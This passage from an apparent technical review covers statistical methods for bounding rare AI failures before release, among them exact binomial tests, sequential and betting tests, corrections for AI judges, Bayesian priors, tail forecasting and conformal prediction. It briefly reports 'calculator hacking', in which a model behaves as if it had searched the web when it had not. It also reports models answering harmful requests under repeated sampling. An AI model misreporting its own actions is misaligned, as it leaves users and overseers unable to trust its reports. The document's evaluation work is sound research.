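The proof assumes that the developer fixed the number of tests beforehand. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying systems trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that about 45 clean episodes are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. It suggests saving effort by adding episodes only if certification is still feasible after the early results. That is sensible, but the extra chance to pass makes false clearances more likely, as with the two-round tests discussed earlier. Suppose a developer with a 1% threshold plans 299 tests and, if exactly one fails, continues to 473, enough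 for a single failure to give a bound just below 1%. A model with a 1% failure rate then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### False holds and power

A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% is well below a 1% threshold, but it has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. This chance of clearing a model that is below the threshold is the power of the test. A developer can raise it by running more tests and allowing some failures. All the designs in this table keep the chance of clearing a model at the threshold to 5%.

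| Tests | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 57% | over 99% |
| 1,941 | 12 | 82% | over 99% |

The best design depends on how safe the developer expects the model to be. If the true failure rate is around 0.1%, going from 299 tests to 473 removes most of the false holds, and further tests add little. If it is around 0.5%, the model has a roughly even chance of passing, even with 1,000 tests.

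Power can also mean the chance of detecting a difference between two models, which usually takes more tests. Kaur estimates that AdvBench has only a 23% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and that an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model. A developer could therefore use AdvBench to show that a new model fails less than 1% of the time, but probably couldn't show that it is safer than the previous model.

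*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026 workshop) applies this reasoning to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. It starts from the hypothesis that the model succeeds at or above a threshold rate, and concludes that the capability is absent only if the results are strong enough to reject that hypothesis. The paper derives exact tests and power curves for any number of trials. Applying them to published evaluations, it finds that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. A test with fewer than 299 trials has no power for a 1% threshold, because even if the model never succeeds, the upper bound on its success rate is above 1%.

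This definition counts a capability as "absent" if the success rate is below a threshold under the test conditions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". More trials would reduce the sampling error but not the doubts about elicitation.

### Stopping early

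A developer can run fewer tests by checking the results as they come in. Abraham Wald developed a method for this, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s for factory quality control. The developer picks an unacceptable failure rate and an acceptable one, say 1% and 0.5%, and keeps a running ratio of the probability of the results under the acceptable rate to their probability under the unacceptable rate. Each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and each failure halves it. The developer clears the model if the ratio reaches 16.4, holds it back if the ratio falls to 0.19, and otherwise keeps testing.

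These limits give roughly the same error rates as the 1,941-test design in the table. By Wald's approximation, a model with a true rate of 0.5% needs about 1,300 tests on average, a third fewer. A model that never fails is cleared after 556 tests. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar reduction of up to 40% on average when the capability is absent.

The saving is relative to a fixed test with the same power. No valid method that relies on the trials alone can clear a model for a 1% threshold after fewer than 299 clean trials, because a model that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass every trial in a shorter run more than 5% of the time. A developer who is confident that the model almost never fails may therefore do better with the simple 299-trial test.

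The running ratio also solves the problem of developers who keep testing until they get the result they want. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes such measures, called e-values, as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. In the example, the hypothesis is that the model fails 1% of the time, which makes the game fair because the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1. A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar, and can't go into debt, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. So a developer who clears the model only when the ratio reaches 20 can check after every test and stop at any time, with at most a 5% chance of a false clearance. Reaching 20 without any failures takes 595 tests, about twice as many as the simple check, but the developer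 can continue after a failure.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of betting to bound the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Developers can often fix known failures, so the remaining worry is the unknown ones. Each test without a new kind of failure increases the gambler's winnings, and each new kind reduces them. The chance of a new kind falls as testing goes on, so the method averages over gamblers who start at different times. The developer stops testing when the bound falls below a chosen level.

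On a set of real sessions with coding agents, this method gave tighter bounds than the Good–Turing estimator, which ecologists use to estimate the chance of finding a new species. It did so even when the Good–Turing bound was valid for only one look at the data. The bound can support a release only if the developer has dealt with the known failures, since a model could fail constantly in a known way and still have a low chance of failing in a new one.

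### Several capabilities at once

A developer that tests for ten dangerous capabilities, with a separate 95% bound for each, can have about a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. This is the same problem as in the ten-step attack discussed earlier. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore include corrections for testing several capabilities together. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of capabilities, so each of the ten has an error rate of 0.5% and needs 528 clean trials instead of 299.

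Whether the developer needs this correction depends on the release gate. If a model must pass all ten tests to be released, 299 trials per test are enough, because a model above the threshold on even one capability would pass that capability's test at most 5% of the time. The correction matters when a single pass has its own consequences, for example if the developer drops the safeguards for each capability that passes. It also matters in the ten-step example, where a pass on any one step clears the model.

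Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give the Simes correction, which is less strict when all the results point the same way. Hochberg's procedure builds on it and clears all ten capabilities after 299 clean trials each, if the results are independent or positively related in a suitable way.

Testing more capabilities also increases false holds. If a model has a true failure rate of 0.1% on each of ten capabilities, and the results are independent, it passes all ten checks 5% of the time with 299 trials each and 0.5% of the time with 528. A gate that covers many capabilities needs longer tests that allow some failures, because allowing none would hold back almost every model.

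Comparisons between models have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), a statistical software library, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models weren't statistically significant after correction.

### Tasks with several steps

Some dangerous tasks take many steps, and a model may almost never complete one in testing. Evaluators can divide such a task into milestones and start the model from a prepared state at each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what evaluators can then infer from a record with no successes about an agent that can try repeatedly after release.

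In their example, a model fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, these results are consistent with a success rate as high as 8.8% at every milestone, because a model with that rate would fail all 40 attempts 2.5% of the time. Such a model would pass all four milestones in a row about once in 17,000 tries. If it must start over after every mistake, its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 milestone attempts. If it keeps its progress after a mistake, it needs only four successes in total, and the limit falls to 10 attempts.

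The same 40 results can therefore support a release in one setting and be nearly useless in another. The calculation also assumes that the model's chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than it was from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier. The tests don't check this assumption, and it could be false for an agent that learns from its mistakes.

### Normal approximations with few failures

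Developers often use simpler formulas that make the interval too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating test questions as a sample from a larger unseen pool and reporting a standard error with every score. For pass-or-fail questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of questions, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. This works well for tests with thousands of questions and moderate scores. But if there are no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, which implies certainty that the model never fails.

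Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true scores they knew. They calculated 95% intervals using the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, averaged over true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The approximation does much worse for rare failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests, and the interval then misses the true rate.

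The choice of formula can change a release decision. With one failure in 300 tests, the normal approximation gives a one-sided upper bound of 0.88%, while the exact bound is 1.6%. A developer who requires the bound to be below 1% would clear the model using the normal approximation but not using the exact bound. With the normal approximation, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% passes 20% of the time instead of 5%.

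Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary and recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval with a flat prior. That is good advice for reporting scores, but the extra width is useful in a release gate because the Clopper–Pearson bound keeps false clearances at or below 5% for every true rate, while the Wilson bound does so only approximately. Under the one-sided Wilson bound, 268 clean tests are enough for a 1% threshold, and a model with a true failure rate of 1% passes all of them 6.8% of the time. The Bayesian bound with a flat prior is almost the same as the exact bound, requiring 298 clean tests instead of 299, though a more informative prior could reduce the number much further.

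### Related test items

Evaluators often write a few scenarios and then produce many variants of each. A model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others too, so ten variants tell the evaluator less than ten separate scenarios would. If each scenario has m variants, and results within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average result increases by a factor called the design effect:

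1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 300 tests give about as much information as 55 independent ones. If all 300 pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent tests would give.

As Kaur notes, putting this smaller number into the binomial formula only approximates the bound. The exact value depends on how failures are distributed across scenarios. If each scenario has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution, a standard model for such data, the bound is 3.4%. If a few scenarios produce failures in about half of their variants and the rest produce none, it is 5.0%. With no failures to compare, a developer can't tell which pattern is right or estimate the correlation. A developer who doesn't want to assume a correlation can count scenarios instead of variants. Thirty scenarios without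 a failure give a bound of 9.5%, which is valid for any correlation within scenarios as long as the scenarios are independent of each other.

When a test produces both passes and failures, developers can estimate the effect of related questions from the data. Miller recommended standard errors that adjust for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was three times the ordinary one. This adjustment needs many separate groups of questions. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage.

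Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the problem on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths questions generated from templates. When the 100 questions in a test came from 100 different templates, the score varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The 95% intervals that treated the questions as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this coverage to 85%. Qiu then estimated a correlation of 0.74 from a pilot study on other questions and widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage to 93%.

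A developer may be able to plan a test from published results instead of running a separate pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found that results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful for planning as results from ten. The correlation was only about 0.04, so it is worth measuring instead of assuming the worst case. But the correction worked poorly for the chance that a model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, with coverage of only 76% on the ten-template test. This is a serious limitation for misuse tests, because attackers can usually try again. These results also come from ordinary successes and failures, so a correlation estimated from them may not hold for rare harmful behaviour.

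*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, 300 tests carry only as much information as 75.

Repeated answers to the same prompt are also related tests. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, for which Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The interval therefore describes the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, rather than the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine safety disclosures from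 AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of failures and tests, and none with the correlation between results.

Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), said that the company measures error bars internally and blamed their absence from publications partly on convention and laziness. He added that even the sample size can be ambiguous when an evaluation has several topics, many questions and repeated answers. Publications should still include an interval despite this ambiguity, and explain how it was calculated.

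### Mistakes by an AI judge

All these bounds assume that someone has correctly identified the failures. Developers often leave this to another language model, which misses some failures and raises false alarms. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to correct for this. They use a small set of answers labelled by people to estimate the judge's detection rate and its false alarm rate. They then convert the threshold for the true failure rate into one for the rate at which the judge flags answers:

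false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × threshold

They also widen the margin to allow for errors in the two estimates.

Suppose a judge detects 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers. It will flag 2% of answers from a model that never fails and 2.78% from a model that fails at the 1% threshold, so the developer has to detect a difference of 0.78 points. If the false alarm rate is estimated from 100 human-labelled safe answers, its standard error is 1.4 points, nearly twice that difference. Reducing the margin for that error to 0.78 points would take around 900 labelled safe answers, however many answers the judge examined. But if people labelled 299 of the model's answers directly and found no failures, those labels alone would be enough to clear the model.

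Feng and colleagues find that their method is more powerful than human labels alone only when the judge is good enough, using a failure threshold of 25% as an example. For rare failures, people could instead check every answer that the judge flags. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch the failures that the judge missed. If the judge detects 80% of failures and people confirm none in 300 tests, the usual bound has to be divided by 0.8 to account for missed failures. This raises it from 0.99% to 1.24%, so the tests no longer show that the failure rate is below a 1% threshold.

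## Narrowing the bound with prior evidence or a model of rare events

After 300 tests without a failure, a developer can bound the failure rate at about 1%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% would take ten times as many tests. A developer who can't run that many can instead use a prior or a model of how rare failures become more common as use grows. Either can make the bound much narrower, but the bound is then only as reliable as the prior or model used.

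### Bounds from a Beta prior

The usual prior for a failure rate is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). After k failures in n tests, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes

Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

and the 95% upper bound is the value with 95% of this distribution below it.

A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate as equally likely. After 300 clean tests, it gives an upper bound of 0.99%. A Beta(1, 9999) prior has a mean of 1 in 10,000 and gives a bound of 0.029% after the same tests. That bound was already 0.030% before any testing, so the tests barely lowered it. Choosing Beta(1, 9999) over the uniform prior has the same effect as adding 9,998 hypothetical clean tests.

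This prior can also outweigh bad test results, because it puts the chance of a failure rate above 1% at about 1 in 10^44. The model would have to fail 87 of the 300 tests before the upper bound rose above 1%. A sensible developer would abandon the prior long before that, but the formula doesn't account for the possibility that the prior is wrong. One way to account for this is to mix two priors. If the developer gives the uniform prior a weight of 10% and Beta(1, 9999) a weight of 90%, three failures in 300 tests raise the uniform prior's weight to about 94%.

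Another remedy is to use a set of priors and report the range of answers, as *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes. If the set runs from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(1, 9999), the upper bound after 300 clean tests ranges from 0.029% to 0.99%. The bound is below a 1% threshold whichever prior is used, but whether it is below a 0.1% threshold depends on the prior. The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't apply to agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

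### What could justify a strong prior

The most obvious evidence for a prior is the previous model's test record. If the old model had about 10,000 clean tests and the new one behaved identically, Beta(1, 9999) would be a reasonable prior. If the developer counts each old test as a tenth of a new one, the prior is roughly Beta(1, 1000) and the bound after 300 clean tests is 0.23%. The right discount depends on how much failure rates change between models.

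OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of how often some common failures would occur. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next response. Another model then counted misbehaviour in 20 categories, and after release the researchers repeated the count on real traffic. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. This supports using a predecessor's record as a prior, at least when little has changed.

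The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A Beta prior with a = 1 and its mean at the forecast would have given a rate that high a probability of about one in a billion. Priors based on earlier models therefore need much heavier tails than this Beta prior has. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so the previous model's record would have contained no sign of it.

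The most serious failures are especially hard to bound. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. An earlier model's clean record is also weak evidence that a new model is safe if the earlier one was safe only because it wasn't capable of harm.

Evidence about a separate safeguard may carry over better to a new model. If a developer uses the same filter on several models, the filter's record doesn't come only from the newest model. But a more capable model may produce harmful outputs unlike any the filter has processed, and attackers may learn to get around it.

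### Stating only part of a prior

Engineers had this problem long before language models. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that engineers often cannot achieve the reliability required of the most critical software, and more often cannot demonstrate it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the immediate prompt for the earlier paper was a requirement that some systems fail less than once per billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 340,000 years for a single system or 340 years for a thousand running at once.

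Kalra and Paddock likewise concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence that self-driving cars are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least this safe would take 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

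Other evidence can narrow the bound if people can express it without inventing a complete prior. An engineer may be able to defend the statement "I am 90% confident that the design meets its goal" but not the exact shape of a Beta distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference takes only the statements the engineer can defend, considers every prior consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the least support to the safety claim.

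Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied this to the RAND example. They supposed that engineers aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and had some confidence, θ, that they had succeeded. The claim to be shown was only that the car is as safe as a human driver. After a clean record, the worst prior has just two possible death rates. One is exactly at the engineering goal, g, and has probability θ. The other is just above the claimed rate, c, where the car is unsafe but the danger is hardest to detect. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

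θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − c)^n]

With θ = 90%, the odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to roughly double them, which takes 69 million miles. With θ = 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. Depending on θ, the method can require much less or much more driving than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. It makes conservative assumptions about anything the engineers don't specify, but it accepts their stated confidence without checking it.

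Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong initial confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They say finding evidence strong enough for the reliability people want from self-driving cars "remains an unsolved problem".

The same calculation works for an AI model. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01% and wants to show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%. The developer needs 76 tests without a failure. With an initial confidence of 50%, the number rises to 296, close to the usual 299, and with 10% it rises to 517.

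If the developer starts out 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.01% and runs 300 clean tests, the upper bound is 0.26%. That is nine times the bound from the Beta(1, 9999) prior, even though that prior gives only a 63% probability that the rate is at most 0.01%. The Beta prior produces a narrower bound because using it also means assuming that the rate can't be much higher than 0.01%, which conservative Bayesian inference does not assume.

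The method can't support a claim below the engineering goal, however many miles a car drives without a failure, because the worst prior can always put the rate exactly at the goal. A single failure can also greatly increase the miles required. To show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the method needs 3.9 billion miles even with θ = 90%, compared with 1.15 billion for a uniform prior. This is because the worst prior now puts the safe possibility at the lowest rate the engineers consider feasible, one death per million billion miles. A death would be extraordinarily unlikely at that rate, so observing one is strong evidence against the safe possibility. Lowering this floor by a factor of ten would add about 560 million miles to the requirement, although nobody could test which floor is right.

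The worst prior also depends on the claim being assessed. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), reusing the worst prior for one claim to support another makes the result too optimistic. A developer therefore has to repeat the calculation for each claim in a safety argument.

### Forecasting from tests to deployment

A clean test record gives little assurance about a large deployment. With a uniform prior, a model that has passed all 300 tests has an even chance of completing the next 300 uses without a failure, but only a 0.03% chance of completing the next million without one. Even with the Beta(1, 9999) prior, the chance for a million uses is only 1%.

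Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures at larger scales from tests that may contain none. They first replaced the pass-or-fail result with an elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to a given query shows the harmful behaviour. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 responses, the elicitation probability is 0.1%. A single response would probably pass, but the elicitation probability shows how close the query came to causing a failure.

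They then converted each elicitation probability, p, to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Queries with higher scores are more dangerous. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = Aψ + B

Jones and colleagues fitted this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n, solved for ψ and converted that score back to a probability.

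For example, suppose that 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. From the first point to the second, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The developer can then predict, without having seen a failure, that the worst of 10,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

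#### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

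The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so as upper bounds they would have about 66% coverage, far short of 95%. Jones and colleagues didn't provide uncertainty estimates, which they left for future work. A developer could raise each forecast by a margin large enough to cover 95% of past errors, but the misses are so large that the resulting bound might be useless.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key words. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would have an elicitation probability above one half.

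The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, an assumption that may fail when attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They think the line could extend to billions of queries, but nobody can check that before release. The forecast for a deployment ten times the size of the test is therefore much better supported than one for a deployment a million times the size.

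### Estimating very small probabilities

Other researchers have tried to measure rare failures by making them more common during testing and then correcting for the change. In early work on this, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often a random input would make a very small model, with one to four layers, choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to work.

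Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output likely, samples them more often and gives each a smaller weight to compensate. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often they would be extreme enough to produce the output. One version of activation extrapolation splits each internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 real states into more than 4 billion artificial ones. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was usually more accurate.

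But importance sampling can fail without warning. If the search doesn't find an input that triggers the output, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton corrected the zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer estimating a real risk wouldn't have those probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu instead divided the rare event into stages. If an internal state has a 10% chance of reaching each of four stages from the one before, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the last, and each 10% step is easy to measure. Their method often had the smallest errors when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad. When underestimates were much worse, the older recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. That bias may suit a release gate, but it doesn't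 guarantee any particular coverage.

#### Larger models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to measure elicitation probabilities in full-sized language models. The researchers altered a model's internal values to make an unsafe version, sampled from that version and reweighted the responses. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the unsafe version. Each harmful response counts as one thousandth of a failure. If 50 of 500 responses are harmful, the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, which is 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 responses from the original model would probably have found no harmful ones.

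Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its single most likely response to each. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it answered 74% of the requests at least once. They also found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

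The same problem affects whole sets of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long responses, using as few as 200 evaluations. They created prompts by turning random numbers into tokens, so each prompt has a known probability, but the prompts don't imitate those of real users. They describe the results as "controlled reference measures" for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

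*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a method closer to ordinary testing to estimate error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% on tests that models answer almost perfectly. The standard errors are about 1% of the estimate. Models that scored above 99.9% still differed in failure rate by a factor of up to 2.4. For failures like these, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether the test represents real use.

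### Bounding the harm from each action

A developer could also release a model with a check that estimates the risk of each action and blocks those above a limit. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out bounds for such a check. The check starts with a set of theories about how the world works, each of which gives a probability that an action will cause harm. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each theory as observations arrive.

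Bengio and colleagues use the highest harm probability among the theories that are still plausible. An average over all the theories may be far too low if the true theory has a low weight and predicts a disaster. To decide which theories are plausible, they rank them from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it.

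Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 40%, respectively. The weighted average probability of harm is 0.58%. The bound is 1% with α = 0.05, which excludes the third theory, and 40% with α = 0.005, which includes it.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be in the set with a prior probability above zero. If α is less than δ times that prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every action at every time. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below about 1 in 20,000, so the check has to include some very improbable theories.

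Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulation where an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. With a very small α, the check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At these values, the bound usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, though it overestimated the risk of most actions.

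#### When the bound blocks too much

In the example with three theories, suppose that harm carries a loss of 99 and blocking a harmless action carries a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.57 from acting and 0.99 from blocking, so a check that uses the 40% bound blocks an action that is worth taking. But this depends on the third theory having a probability of 1%. If it were 5%, the average chance of harm would be above 2% and blocking would be right. A cautious bound therefore blocks too much when there is good evidence that the alarming theory is improbable, but it is easier to defend when that low probability is mostly a guess from the prior.

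More data usually helps by ruling out false theories, but it can't separate two theories that predict the same observations and disagree only about harm. The bound could then block harmless actions forever. Bengio and colleagues say that limiting this overcaution is an open problem, and suggest that an agent might learn from a mentor's demonstrations which actions are safe.

### Where the assumptions can be tested

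| Method | What it assumes | Where a developer can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Beta prior | Earlier evidence applies to the new model, and the prior has the right shape | Past releases, for failures common enough to count |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The stated confidence in the engineering goal is justified | Past systems for which engineers stated similar confidence, if their failure rates are now known |
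| Extreme-value forecast | The highest scores follow a straight line, and users send queries like those in the test | A larger set of held-back queries, then traffic after release |
| Importance sampling or stages | The search finds the main routes to failure, and the prompts represent real use | Ordinary sampling of less rare failures, or models with a known rare failure planted in them |
| Harm bound from theories | The true theory is in the set and has enough prior probability | Simulations in which the researchers know the truth |

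These tests work best for fairly common failures, but developers most need the methods for failures too rare to observe. A developer can reduce this gap by making a modest claim. If the methods have worked for failure rates of 1 in 10,000, a claim about a rate of 1 in 100,000 needs less extrapolation than a claim about 1 in a billion.

Developers should also report the bound with and without the extra assumptions, so that a regulator can see whether the decision depends on them.

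## Conformal prediction and the width it costs

Priors and tail models narrow a bound by adding assumptions. Conformal prediction turns the past errors of any forecasting method into a bound for the next case, and it needs only the much weaker assumption of exchangeability, meaning that reordering the past cases and the new one would not change their joint probability. In exchange for this weaker assumption, the bounds can be very wide, and with too few past cases they have no upper limit.

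### From past errors to a bound

Most applications use the split version of the method, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe step by step. Suppose a developer wants to forecast how new models will score on an expensive test of a dangerous capability. It first builds a forecasting formula from one group of past models, perhaps by relating their results on cheap tests to their results on the expensive one. It then applies the formula to n other past models and records the error for each, which is the actual score minus the forecast. After sorting the errors, it takes the k-th smallest, where

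k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the permitted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The upper bound for a new model is its forecast plus this error.

With 39 held-out models and α = 5%, k is 38, so the developer uses the second-largest error. If that error is 12 points and the formula forecasts a score of 40%, the upper bound is 52%.

A developer who wants both upper and lower limits can use the absolute value of each error. The method also works for categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". The developer can choose any score that measures how badly a candidate answer fits a case, and the prediction set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the k-th smallest past score. A bad formula doesn't reduce the coverage, but its large errors make the sets wide.

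The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. If the cases are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions when ranked with the n past errors. It is within the bound exactly when it is among the k smallest, which happens with probability k/(n + 1), and k was chosen to make this at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, the coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

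This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution, but it does require the developer to fix the formula before testing it on the held-out models. If the developer compares two formulas on the held-out models and keeps the one with the smaller errors, those errors will tend to be smaller than the error on a new model, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### The smallest useful sample

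When n is small, k can be larger than n, so there is no k-th smallest error to use and the bound is infinite. For a test scored from 0 to 100%, the bound is then 100%, which adds no information. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes in its proof of coverage that this happens whenever α is below 1/(n + 1). A finite bound therefore requires at least 19 past cases for 95% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

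With 19 past cases, the 95% bound is the largest past error. The new error has a 1 in 20 chance of being larger than all 19, and the ranks don't show how much larger it might be. A developer with ten past errors could calculate a 95% bound, or even a 99.9% one, by assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, but the bound would depend mostly on that assumption.

### Forecasting a new model's capability

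Few developers have scores from 19 past models on the same dangerous-capability test. With nine models, a finite conformal prediction bound can guarantee at most 90% coverage.

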